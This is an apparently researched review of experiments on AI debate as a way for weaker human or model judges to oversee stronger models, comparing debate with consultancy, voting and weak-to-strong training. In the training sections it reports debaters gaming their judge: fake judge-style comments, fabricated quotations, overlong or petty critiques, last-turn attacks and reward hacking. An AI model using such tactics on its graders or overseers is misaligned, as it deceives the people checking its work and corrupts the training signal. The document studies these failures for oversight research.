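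Researchers in China wrote much of the criticism and some of the replies. The 2024 study with worked examples had lead authors at Zhejiang University and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. The study covering nine benchmarks had two lead authors, who both did the work as interns at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. TrueMAD also comes from Zhejiang University. Papers are still inconsistent in how they compare debate with voting. CortexDebate, published by Sun and colleagues in 2025, included a vote without debate among its baselines, while the main TrueMAD experiments a year later did not include a vote using the same amount of compute.

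### What a loss to voting means for oversight

All these studies measure the accuracy of the models' final answers. For oversight, voting cannot replace debate, because it gives a weaker judge an answer and a vote count but no reasons to check. In the circle puzzle, nine votes for 3 would only confirm the judge's mistake, while the coin test could correct it. If the models had learned to mislead the judge, more votes would not add any protection.

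Experiments with identical copies also provide little evidence about how much a weaker judge can learn. A copy could have produced most of the arguments it reads, so they add little to what it already knows. Because a weaker judge could not have produced them, it can learn more from a good argument but is also more easily misled by a bad one.

Bad arguments are a danger here too. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 argue for opposite verdicts and try to win, with GPT-4o-mini also serving as the judge. The judge's F2 score was 24.9, far below the 82.2 that GPT-4o-mini scored alone and the 74.1 that DeepSeek-R1 scored alone. Since the judge was the same model as one of the debaters, this was not a test of a weaker judge.

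Voting is also a useful baseline for oversight experiments. If the stronger models are honest and usually right, a weaker judge can do well by accepting their majority answer. Debate is worth the extra work only when the judge has reason to doubt that majority.

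## Whether debate helps a weaker judge

Researchers test debate as a method of oversight by comparing a judge's accuracy after a debate with a similar judge's accuracy alone or after consultancy. They need questions with known answers, debaters who can find those answers, and a judge who cannot find them alone.

### Two ways to make a judge weaker

In most of the early experiments, the debaters read a science-fiction story of roughly 5,000 words, while the judge saw only a question about it, two possible answers and the passages that the debaters quoted. Software marked each quotation that matched the story exactly, so a debater could quote a passage misleadingly but could not pass off an invented one as genuine. At first the judge could only guess, because the answer depended on the unread story.

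Later experiments mostly rely on a gap in capability instead. Researchers pair a strong model with a weaker one on mathematics or programming problems, or ask people about subjects outside their expertise. This kind of gap is harder to create because a weaker model may already answer many of the questions correctly without debate, which leaves little room for improvement.

Consultancy comes from *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, a 2023 study by Julian Michael and colleagues at New York University. The consultant argues for the correct answer in half the sessions and for an incorrect one in the rest, and the judge can ask questions. The researchers designed consultancy to represent a worst case of training on human feedback, in which people reward answers they cannot check and the model learns to sound right.

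Consultancy is easy for debate to beat because the consultant is assigned to argue for the wrong answer on half the questions. A judge that always accepts the consultant's answer will be right 50% of the time, however much the consultant knows. If the consultant chose which answer to defend, and chose correctly on 90% of questions, the same judge would be right 90% of the time. Some researchers therefore also test open consultancy, in which the consultant chooses.

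### Experiments with a hidden text

Alicia Parrish and colleagues ran the first of these experiments in 2022, with people as both debaters and judges. Neither one-turn nor two-turn debates significantly improved the judges' accuracy, according to *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024).

The New York University study gave debate a better chance. Most of its debaters came from the university's debate team, and the judge could question both sides and decide when to stop. The judge also stated a probability for each answer after every round, and earned a score of

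log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the final probability on the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge asked for another round. A judge who stopped at once and said 50% would score −1. After two extra rounds, a judge who put 90% on the correct answer would score −0.25, and one who put 90% on the wrong answer would score −3.42.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used models as debaters. A script generated 16 versions of each argument and kept the one that another model rated most likely to persuade the judge. The table shows how often judges chose the correct answer in the two studies.

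| Debaters | Judges | Alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (2023) | People | About 50% | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 (2023) | People | About 50% | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (2024) | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (2024) | Models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Debate worked better than consultancy except when the debater was the 2023 version of GPT-4, which was bad at deceiving judges. Judges were right 87% of the time when GPT-4 acted as a dishonest consultant, but only 60% of the time when a person did. GPT-4 also quoted less than half as much of the story as people did and often repeated quotations. With people as consultants, the judges' average score was −1.24, which is worse than they would have scored by answering 50% at the start and ending the session. Their average after debates between people was −0.89.

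More skilled debaters should make debate more reliable if the truth is easier to defend. Khan and colleagues tested this with Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. If the debater with the correct answer has an advantage of d points, the judge chooses correctly with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

An advantage of zero corresponds to 50% accuracy, and the model judges' 76% corresponds to an advantage of about 200 points. Across 20 debaters built from four models, those more persuasive overall had a larger advantage when they argued for the truth. But judges made more mistakes as consultants became more persuasive.

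These are good results for debate, but some of the gain comes from the quotations. A judge who knows nothing about a story will learn something from any well-chosen passage, and having an opponent ensures that the judge sees passages from both sides. This helps when a supervisor lacks time to read the evidence.

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether debate still helps when the judge can see everything. Only three of their nine tasks hid a text from the judge. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges were the same model or weaker ones. Debate beat ordinary consultancy on every task. It also beat the judge answering alone when a text was hidden, though a judge who could read the text did better still. On the other tasks, which included mathematics, logic and science questions, debate had little or no advantage over a somewhat weaker judge answering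 alone.

The same study compared debate with open consultancy, in which a consultant chooses which answer to argue for. The judge believed the consultant equally often whether it was right or wrong. When an opponent was present, the judge accepted the chosen answer slightly less often if it was correct and much less often if it was incorrect. This tradeoff is good for training, because a judge that approves a model's mistakes teaches the model to repeat them.

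### People judging a stronger model

By 2026 researchers could test people against models that knew far more than they did about many subjects. Carro and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of statements on ten topics, including nuclear fusion, exoplanets and quantum computers. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, constraining an existing market. The false one was that it funded exploratory research into such flights and concluded that they were not viable. In the debate, one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 pointed to Concorde, which began commercial service in 1976, and the other replied that nobody can ban something that doesn't exist.

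The study kept answers from 507 people across five experiments. Most were in variants that tested group discussion or asked a different question after the debate, so the main comparison involves 172 people. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| | Debate (92 people) | Consultancy (80 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before | 38 (41.3%) | 41 (51.3%) |
| Correct after | 53 (57.6%) | 39 (48.8%) |
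| Wrong at first, then right | 19 of 54 (35%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |
| Right at first, then wrong | 4 of 38 (11%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |
| Average confidence, before and after | 58 and 68 | 57 and 73 |

The main gain of 16 points is hard to interpret because the groups started ten points apart. The group that gained started at 41.3%, below what random guessing would score. The final scores were 57.6% and 48.8%, and in groups of this size, chance would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time.

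The changes of mind are better evidence because they account for each person's starting answer. After a debate, people with a wrong answer were about three times as likely to change it as people with a right one. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as 19 to 4 would happen about 0.3% of the time. After correcting for the number of tests they ran, Carro and colleagues report p = 0.028. People who heard a consultant changed their minds more often, but about equally in both directions, and they ended up more confident than people who read a debate.

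Debate only partly corrected false beliefs. Before the experiment, Carro and colleagues asked each person a general question about the topic, such as whether supersonic aircraft exist. People who got this question wrong judged the specific statements correctly 20.0% of the time before the debate and 44.4% afterwards, a large rise that still left them below the 50% expected from guessing.

A supervisor might do better by combining several judges' verdicts or discarding uncertain ones. Carro and colleagues sorted judges who had read the same debate into groups of three. The majority verdict was correct 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting each vote by confidence gave 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate in a chat room did not improve accuracy further. Single judges were correct in 61.3% of all their verdicts, and in 74.0% of those they gave with a confidence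 of at least 75 out of 100.

None of these accuracies would make a good training signal by itself, and the task was simple compared with reviewing an AI agent's research. The researchers also wrote the statements themselves, and no subject experts checked them. But no text was hidden from the judges, and the debaters knew much more than the judges did, so the result is more relevant to oversight than another success with a hidden story would be.

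### When a weaker model is the judge

Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to weaker models. The table shows six of the judges' accuracies before and after reading them.

| Judge | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

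Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. Gemma, a small model, went from fairly good to no better than chance. Most of these judges had already learned the facts in training, so the debates could add little, but the false side could still mislead them.

The researchers told some judges to adopt a false general belief, so that the models would start from mistakes as people did. Debate then helped Gemini 2.5 Pro, which improved from 50.3% to 60.1% on average across true and false starting beliefs, but Claude Sonnet 4 went from 52.3% to 50.8%. These figures are hard to interpret because the researchers prompted the judge both to answer from the assigned point of view and to give it up if the arguments were strong enough. A model that kept its false belief may have been following instructions.

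Elasky and colleagues offer an explanation for such mixed results. In their design, one model proposes a solution to a programming or logic problem, and a copy of that model, acting as critic, says whether it agrees. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct. They compare this setup with open consultancy, in which the proposer argues for an answer it chose.

The researchers scored the judges with macro-F1. For each verdict, correct or incorrect, F1 combines P, the share of such verdicts that are right, and R, the share of such cases that the judge finds:

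F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two verdicts, so it is low for a judge that approves everything, as judges tend to do under consultancy. Suppose 70% of solutions are correct and a judge approves all of them. The judge is right 70% of the time, but its F1 is 0.82 for correct solutions and 0 for incorrect ones, so its macro-F1 is only 0.41.

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Gain over consultancy, in points |
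|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 |

The two small differences could easily be due to chance. The Qwen gain in the top row fell to 7.3 points when the researchers simplified the judge's prompt, mainly because consultancy improved. Where debate helped, the share of incorrect solutions that the judge approved fell by 7 to 10 points, and the judge did not reject many more correct ones.

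Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. The debaters were better than the judge at solving the problems in all five pairings, but debate failed in the two where the critic and the judge were about equally good at spotting errors.

The judges in those pairings also checked solutions less often. When gpt-oss-20B reached a correct verdict in consultancy, it had worked through the solution itself in 67% to 82% of cases. With a critic present, the share fell to between 16% and 31%, and the judge mostly summarised what each side had said. The judges that benefited from debate still checked in at least 90% of cases. The better critics and the more careful judges occurred in the same three pairings, so the study cannot show which matters more.

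After a successful debate, the judge's score was within three points of the critic's own, so a developer could have obtained nearly the same verdicts by asking the critic alone. This works as long as the critic is honest, and here the critic was an ordinary model that was free to agree and had not been trained to win arguments. The experiments did not test the case where a judge is necessary, which is when nobody can trust the critic.

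The judge reached the same verdict on 94% to 99% of problems whether it read the whole debate or only the opening statements. In a June 2026 update, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) added mathematics problems and instead described the condition for debate to help as a minimum level of capability in the judge. That fits the 2024 finding that debate may help a judge who is weaker than the debaters, but not one who is much weaker. It fits less well with the results for human judges, who presumably knew the least compared with the debaters and still improved.

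### Training debaters against a weaker judge

The results so far come from human debaters and from models prompted to debate, whereas the 2018 proposal was to train the models on the judge's verdicts. Training makes debate more dangerous, because a model that argues before the same judge thousands of times can learn what that judge gets wrong.

Early attempts to train debaters had mixed results. In a 2023 Anthropic progress update, Ansh Radhakrishnan described one attempt that did not significantly raise judges' accuracy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports the first clear improvement, on questions about a hidden text. Half of the debaters in that study had to argue for a wrong answer.

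Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, gave debate a harder test. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model acts as the grader during training. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics, and one model learned both sides of the debate:

1. In the role of Alice, the model writes a solution.
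2. In the role of Bob, it reads Alice's solution and writes a critique.
3. The judge, a smaller model called Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads both and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct.
4. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favour, r, and Bob's is 1 − r. If six of the eight votes favour Alice, she earns 0.75 and Bob earns 0.25.
5. Training makes high-scoring solutions and critiques more likely. The judge never changes and never sees an answer key.

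The judge could solve 66.7% of the test problems itself. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it. Its accuracy peaked at 74.7% with Bob's critiques and at 72.6% when the judge read Alice's solution alone. When the researchers used the true answers as the reward, it peaked at 77.3%. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between a weak judge and a perfect grader:

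(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45.

The two-point gain is small and matters less than the results after accuracy peaked. Without Bob, the judge approved more and more of Alice's solutions while fewer of them were correct. This is reward hacking, in which a model scores well by exploiting the grader's errors instead of doing the task well. With Bob, accuracy stayed near its peak for much longer. This is valuable for tasks without an answer key, because a developer cannot see when accuracy starts to fall and so cannot tell when to stop training.

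The researchers tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts have no relation to the truth. If TP and FP are the numbers of correct and incorrect solutions that the judge approves, and TN and FN are the numbers of incorrect and correct solutions it rejects, then

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

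Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge approves 65 of those and 10 of the 30 incorrect ones. Its Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 0.63. If Alice learns to be more convincing, the judge might approve 69 correct solutions and 25 incorrect ones. Her average reward then rises from 0.75 to 0.94 and the judge's MCC falls to 0.29, although she solves no more problems.

In the version without Bob, Alice's tricks were crude. Alice added comments written as if by the judge or an opponent, and about 90% of the solutions contained them by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's replies shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. These tricks did not develop when Bob was there to criticise the solution, though Alice still skipped steps and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

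In early runs, Bob also exploited the judge by writing longer and longer critiques. He won almost every debate because the judge favoured long arguments. Kenton and colleagues had to penalise critiques that went over a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. They expect debaters to exploit the judge unless the rules restrain them. The drawback of a word limit is that some errors take more than 150 words to explain.

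Instructions to be honest had no lasting effect, because the reward for winning overrode them. Bob ended up raising the same petty objections whether he was told to confirm correct solutions or to find the strongest evidence against Alice. The reward's effect also worked in the developers' favour, because Alice learned to solve the problems even when told to give wrong answers.

To test a larger gap, the researchers weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. Bob then invented quotations from Alice's solution, and the judge often failed to catch them. Letting Alice reply to Bob restored most of the lost accuracy. Rebuttals had made no difference with the stronger judge, as Elasky and colleagues also found with theirs, so they may be worth including only when a judge cannot check a critique alone.

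In another experiment, the researchers used the true answers, which Bob did not see, to reward him whenever he led the judge to the right verdict. He improved slowly, but when they instead rewarded him for classifying the solutions himself, he learned to do so quite well. The obstacle seems to be the judge, whose verdicts may respond too little or too erratically to Bob's explanations for him to learn what a good one looks like. That is a bad sign for the hope that debaters will learn to enlighten a weak judge rather than just keep each other in check.

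The experiment was also small, with three training runs without Bob, four with him and one with true answers. The researchers estimated a 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several answers to the same problem as independent.

In the same year, Wells and colleagues trained debaters on easier mathematics problems, and the judge got worse. Their critic learned to condemn every solution emphatically, and the judge rejected more and more correct ones. In longer debates, the critic first agreed with a solution, then attacked it in the last message, when nobody could reply. The solutions still became more accurate, perhaps because the judge remained somewhat more likely to accept a good solution than a bad one.

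Kenton and colleagues suggest that Wells and colleagues' model could already solve most of the problems, so it had little to learn about mathematics and more to gain from rhetoric. But their own critic also took over the debate until they limited its length. Both teams found that a critic will learn to exploit a weak judge if the rules allow it. They disagree about whether simple rules can prevent this, and so far only Kenton and colleagues have evidence that they can.

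It is also unclear whether the critic needs training at all. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies scalable oversight, imitated training in 2026 by sampling 50 solutions to a problem and favouring those that won over the judge. If a procedure draws n solutions at random from a pool of N and keeps the judge's favourite, the chance that it keeps the solution ranked r-th from the bottom is

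(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ.

With ten draws from a pool of 50, the judge's favourite is selected 18% of the time, compared with 2% for a single draw. On programming problems, solutions selected this way without a critic did better with the judge but were less accurate. Adding a critic removed the problem, but also selecting the most effective critiques made no clear difference.

Kenton and colleagues found the opposite, since a critic that did not train along with Alice was no better than having no critic. Selection can only favour arguments that a model already produces sometimes, whereas training can teach it tricks it would almost never have tried. An untrained critic may be good enough against selected arguments but fail against tricks learned in training. Arcadia Alignment's main tests also used only 28 problems, which is too few to detect a small benefit.

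### What only human judges can show

Researchers often use a weaker model in place of a person as the judge, but the two can give quite different results. In the hidden-text experiments of Khan and colleagues, people's accuracy was 12 percentage points higher than models' after a debate and 24 points higher after consultancy. If only models had judged, consultancy would have seemed almost useless. In the experiments of Carro and colleagues, people benefited from debates that did not help most models.

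Part of the reason is that a model judge has read much of what the debaters have read. It may already know the answer, and when it is wrong, it may be wrong for the same reasons they are. Kenton and colleagues suggested in 2024 that models may also be bad at judging debates because developers train and test them mainly on answering questions directly. People have real misconceptions, limited patience and a tendency to trust confident speakers, which researchers cannot reliably reproduce by telling a model what to believe.

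Human judges can also reveal why a debate failed. Judges in the New York University study made about 24 wrong decisions after debates between people. In about 11 of these cases, the honest debater did not use important evidence, which a more skilled debater might have found. In about nine, the judge overlooked a clear argument, and in six, the judge stopped after a single round, before either side could answer the other. Requiring a second round would be an easy fix for this last problem. Judges were also overconfident, which is harder to fix. Those who were at least 95% sure were right only 88% of the time.

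Model judges are easier to use at scale than human judges. Khan and colleagues needed more than a thousand hours of human work to compare a few methods, and training requires far more verdicts than people could supply. If developers use an older model to supervise the training of a newer one, experiments with model judges test that plan directly. People would still have to find out whether they can trust the older model's verdicts.

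The studies with human judges have not yet tested the main danger, which is that debaters trained to win a judge's verdict will learn to deceive the judge. Their debaters were people, or models that had not been trained against the human judges. The critics that learned to bluff and fabricate quotations were judged by a model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. A person might see through such tricks more easily, but a critic trained on human verdicts would be rewarded for finding the ones that work on people.

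## Chinese studies that treat debate as oversight, and what they leave out

Western experiments have tested debate with weaker judges, and at least four teams in China have also studied debate, or something close to it, as a way to supervise models stronger than their supervisors. This framing is rare in the much larger Chinese literature on multi-agent debate.

### Who cites the 2018 proposal

Liang and colleagues do not cite the OpenAI proposal, even in the expanded 2024 version of their paper. They name Du and colleagues and Xiong and colleagues as the related research on debate. Chan and colleagues mention Liang's and Du's frameworks in the ChatEval paper's discussion of earlier work, but not the proposal. Du and colleagues do cite it and call it the most similar earlier work, so anyone who followed up Liang's references would have found it quickly. Liang and colleagues were also thinking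 about alignment to some extent, since they list "AI feedback for model alignment" as future work.

CortexDebate, by Sun and colleagues, cites three studies of oversight debate, but not the 2018 proposal, as examples of how debaters take turns. It lists the 2023 theory of doubly-efficient debate and the New York University experiment under "sequential debate", in which models write one after another. It lists the hidden-text experiments of Khan and colleagues under "parallel debate", in which models write at the same time. Sun and colleagues object that sequential debate gets slower as the number of models grows, but this matters little for a method with two debaters. They do not mention the weaker judge, which is the reason for all three studies.

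None of these three Chinese papers mentions the 2018 proposal, while the one Western paper does. Four papers are far too few to estimate how common the omission is in either place, and many Western papers on multi-agent debate may also leave the proposal out.

Oversight researchers seem to know the literature on multi-agent debate better than multi-agent debate researchers know the literature on oversight. Three Chinese papers on oversight cite the 2018 proposal: *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2025), *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) and *Debate with Images* (Fang, Hou and colleagues). Lang and colleagues also cite Liang, Chan and Du, whose work they describe as debate in "several other applications", and Fang and colleagues cite ChatEval. In the West, Elasky and colleagues cite Du.

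Researchers in China could easily find the proposal. Jiaming Ji of Peking University, a corresponding author of the study on images, led a long 2023 survey of AI alignment that presents debate as one of several methods of scalable oversight. Lang's and Wen's teams both cite the survey.

### Weak-to-strong generalization

Two of the Chinese studies combine debate with weak-to-strong generalization, a kind of experiment that OpenAI introduced in 2023. It asks what a strong model learns from a supervisor who makes mistakes, and a small model stands in for the human supervisor. The standard version has three steps:

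1. Researchers train a small model on correct labels for a task. Its accuracy is the weak performance.
2. The small model labels new examples, with some errors, and a large model trains on those labels. The large model's accuracy is the weak-to-strong performance.
3. Another copy of the large model trains on correct labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling.

The usual measure is the share of the gap that the large model closes:

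performance gap recovered = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (ceiling − weak).

If the small model scores 90.0%, the large model trained on its labels scores 91.5%, and the ceiling is 93.4%, the large model has recovered 1.5 of the 3.4 points between the small model and the ceiling, or 44%. The large model can outperform the small one because it already has much of the relevant knowledge, and the labels mainly specify the task.

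Scalable oversight tries to improve the supervisor's labels, while weak-to-strong generalization studies what the student learns from the labels as they are. A natural way to combine the two is to have strong models debate, let the small supervisor use the debate to label examples, and train the large student on those labels.

### A debate before a very small judge

Sang, Wang and colleagues (2024) at Beijing Jiaotong University tried this combination first, in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning*. They used SciQ, a set of science exam questions. The judge saw each question with one possible answer and had to decide whether that answer was right. Half of the answers were right, so guessing would score 50%.

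The judge was a chat model from Alibaba's Qwen family with 1.8 billion parameters and no training on the task. The debaters were copies of a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, and so was the student. The procedure had four steps:

1. One debater explains why the answer is right and the other explains why it is wrong. Neither sees the other's explanation.
2. In each later round, the debaters read each other's latest explanation and rewrite their own.
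3. The judge reads the two explanations from the last round and answers yes or no.
4. The student trains on 5,000 of the judge's labels, half of them "yes" and half "no".

The researchers also tried a simpler kind of help, in which the larger model wrote background knowledge about the question without taking a side, and the judge read that instead of a debate.

| Help for the judge | Judge's accuracy | Student's accuracy |
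|---|---|---|
| None | 67.6% | 82.6% |
| One round of debate | 64.2% | 81.9% |
| Two rounds | 66.2% | 82.2% |
| Three rounds | 66.7% | 82.2% |
| Background knowledge | 74.9% | 84.8% |

The judge's score fell by 3.4 points after one round of debate, and further rounds only brought it back to 0.9 points below where it started. On a test set of 2,000 items, that remaining shortfall is 18 items, which could easily be chance. The initial drop is 68 items, which is less likely to be chance.

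Sang and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that the models were not capable enough. The debaters were base models, which have learned to continue text but not to follow instructions, and the judge was too small to handle the long prompt. In one example, the question was what organic chemistry studies, and the proposed answer was "hydrogen". Without a debate, the judge rejected this answer. It accepted the answer after a debate in which one side said that hydrogen is the most abundant element in living organisms and the other said that organic chemistry deals with compounds containing carbon. The prompts also differed in that only the debate prompt required a one-word verdict, but the judge does seem to have lost track of the question.

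The other explanation, that debate suits subjective questions and SciQ's have definite answers, is hard to accept. Oversight debate relies on an opponent being able to point out flaws in false claims, which should favour questions with definite answers. The first explanation also fits better with Western results. Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that debate had mixed effects when the judge could see everything the debaters saw, as it could here. The partial recovery over three rounds resembles their 2026 finding that extra turns helped more when the judge was weaker.

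The larger model's plain statement of background facts was more useful than a debate in which one side had to argue for a falsehood, because the model was not given any incentive to mislead. Combining the verdicts from 11 separate runs with this background knowledge raised the judge's accuracy further, to 76.8%. But the experiment did not include a dishonest helper, the case oversight debate is meant for.

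More accurate labels also did not always produce better students. In another part of the study, with older GPT-2 models, the researchers combined several weak teachers in two ways. One combination was 71.9% accurate and the other 71.4%, but students of the less accurate one did slightly better. This is a reason to measure the judge's accuracy as well as the student's when assessing a debate method.

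### Debate transcripts as training material

Lang and colleagues, at Alibaba's Tongyi Lab, reached the opposite conclusion with the same family of models and some of the same questions. They presented the work orally in a special track on AI alignment at the 2025 conference of AAAI, a large association for AI research. They describe it as the first demonstration of scalable oversight combined with weak-to-strong generalization. Sang's team had already tried the combination, but Lang's paper does not cite them. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists both studies.

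Their main change was to train the weak model, Qwen-7B, to use debates. The researchers assigned two copies of Qwen-14B opposite sides of a question and had them argue for three turns. The first copy defended its side, the second defended its own and listed flaws in the opening argument, and the first replied. The researchers then trained Qwen-7B on the questions and transcripts together, using correct labels. Qwen-7B labeled new questions with new transcripts, and they trained Qwen-14B on those labels.

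The researchers suspected that a small model could not make full use of a long transcript, so they trained four copies and averaged their predictions. All four copies read the same debate about each question in a "finetune ensemble", while each read a different debate in a "debate ensemble". The table gives accuracy on four tasks: SciQ, yes/no questions about a passage (BoolQ), commonsense questions about everyday stories (CosmosQA), and a set of human preferences between chatbot replies (AnthropicHH).

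| | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA | AnthropicHH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model without debate | 90.0% | 86.0% | 87.5% | 48.8% |
| Student of that weak model | 91.5% | 88.0% | 88.2% | 49.5% |
| Student of one weak model with debates | 91.7% | 88.2% | 88.4% | 49.5% |
| Student of four, same debate | 91.8% | 88.3% | 88.4% | 49.7% |
| Student of four, different debates | 92.6% | 88.7% | 88.8% | 50.2% |
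| Ceiling | 93.4% | 89.9% | 89.8% | 50.8% |

The full method recovered 76.5% of the gap on SciQ, compared with 44.1% without debate. Because the gap is small, this improvement is only 1.1 points of accuracy. On human preferences, the method recovered 70% of the gap, but there was hardly any gap to recover. Every model scored close to 50%, which is what guessing would give on a balanced set, so even the model trained on correct labels had learned almost nothing about the task.

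Most of the gain came from using four different debates. With a single weak model, debate added only 0.2 points on three tasks and nothing on the fourth. Four copies of the model that read the same debate did little better than one, so averaging alone does not explain the gain. Lang and colleagues themselves attribute it to the variety in the material. But four different explanations by a neutral model, like the background knowledge in the Beijing study, might have provided that variety just as well.

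The comparison with consultancy does not settle this. With a consultant arguing for a randomly chosen answer, the student scored 91.5% on SciQ, 1.1 points below the full debate method. But the paper is unclear on whether the consultancy version also used four different transcripts. If it used one, the fair comparison is with the single weak model that read debates, and debate's advantage shrinks to 0.2 points. The researchers also acknowledge that consultancy is a fairly weak baseline.

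They also report only the student's accuracy after debate, not the weak model's. The question for oversight is whether debate makes the supervisor's judgments more accurate, and here readers have to infer the answer from what a different model learned.

One of their own examples shows how weak these debates could be. The question was what people use to lift heavy loads of scrap iron, and the proposed answer, "electromagnets", was right. The opposing debater claimed that the magnetic field is too weak to lift heavy objects. The other debater's reply never addressed the strength of the field and just repeated that electromagnets lift magnetic materials, though Lang and colleagues write that it convincingly exposed the false claims. A judge who did not know the answer would have had little basis for choosing between them. Accuracy also fell steadily as debates ran past the third turn, which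 the researchers put down to the debaters' trouble with long transcripts.

The results of the two teams conflict less than their conclusions suggest. With one judge and no special measures, debate did slight harm in Beijing and slight good at Alibaba. Several differences could account for the rest:

- **Training.** Alibaba's weak model had seen up to 10,000 labelled examples with transcripts, and could learn which kinds of argument tend to go with right answers. The Beijing judge had to work this out from a prompt.
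- **Size.** The Alibaba model had 7 billion parameters and the Beijing judge 1.8 billion. The debaters were twice the judge's size in one case and about four times its size in the other.
- **Variety.** The Beijing judge read one debate about each item, and Alibaba's best result came from four.

Training is probably the most important of these, but it relies on correct labels, which a supervisor lacks on hard tasks. It might be sensible for a developer to train a judge on questions with known answers and then use it on harder ones. But Alibaba's team did not test whether the judge's skill would carry over, because they drew the training questions and the new questions from the same datasets.

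### Critiques of critiques

Wen and colleagues, at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the social media company Xiaohongshu, ran the Chinese study that comes closest to oversight by people. They start from the common observation that checking an answer is easier than producing one, and suggest that the same applies to critiques. Judging an existing critique of a difficult proof may be easier than finding the proof's errors unaided, and judging a critique of that critique might be easier still.

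The method works in levels:

1. Two answers to a question, with their reasoning, form the base.
2. A first-order critique compares the two answers and gives its own answer.
3. A second-order critique reads both answers and two first-order critiques, and gives its own answer.
4. A third-order critique also reads two second-order critiques.

If every answer or critique takes about the same effort, a first-order critique requires the total effort of three answers, a second-order critique that of five, and a third-order critique that of seven. The researchers therefore compared each level with a majority vote among lower-level judgments that took the same total effort, a control that many studies of debate leave out.

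They recruited 32 people with bachelor's degrees, most of them full-time data annotators. At first, people did all the answering and critiquing, working on 64 multiple-choice questions from each of five sources, including English tests, university entrance exams and the civil service exam. The table shows their accuracy.

| Test | Answer | First-order critique | Vote among first-order critiques | Second-order critique |
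|---|---|---|---|---|
| College English | 49.1% | 58.1% | 60.8% | 60.9% |
| Entrance exam, mathematics | 66.3% | 82.5% | 86.6% | 90.6% |
| Entrance exam, Chinese | 71.6% | 78.7% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Figure puzzles | 65.0% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 79.7% |
| Civil service exam | 69.7% | 84.4% | 84.9% | 85.9% |

Accuracy rose at every level. But a second-order critique was at most 4 points more accurate than a vote among first-order critiques that took the same total effort, and a single question is worth 1.6 points. In Chinese the two were equally accurate. The third level, which the researchers tried on two tests, did better, reaching 67.2% in English and 93.8% in mathematics, about 4 and 3 points above the best vote. People became more confident at higher levels and usually took less time, so judging critiques seems to be easier, even where it is hardly more accurate than voting.

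The experiment with AI answers matters more for oversight. The researchers chose harder mathematics and English questions, on which the annotators did worse than the models. Qwen2.5-7B or the much larger Qwen2.5-72B wrote the answers and all the lower-level critiques, and a person made the final judgment. The table gives the number of correct answers out of 64, calculated from the published percentages. The model's own score can end in a half because it is an average.

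| Test and model | Person alone | Model's answers | Person reading two answers | Also reading critiques | Also reading second-order critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7B | 28 | 29.5 | 34 | 36 | 35 |
| Mathematics, 72B | 28 | 40.5 | 44 | 45 | 42 |
| English, 7B | 22 | 33.5 | 38 | 43 | 41 |
| English, 72B | 22 | 42 | 43 | 41 | 46 |
| Total of 256 | 100 | 145.5 | 159 | 165 | 164 |

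People did far better with the models' help than alone, but most of the improvement came from seeing the answers. Someone who copied the model would have scored about 145 in total, and people who read two answers and judged for themselves scored 159. Adding critiques led to six more correct answers, and adding critiques of those critiques then reduced the total by one.

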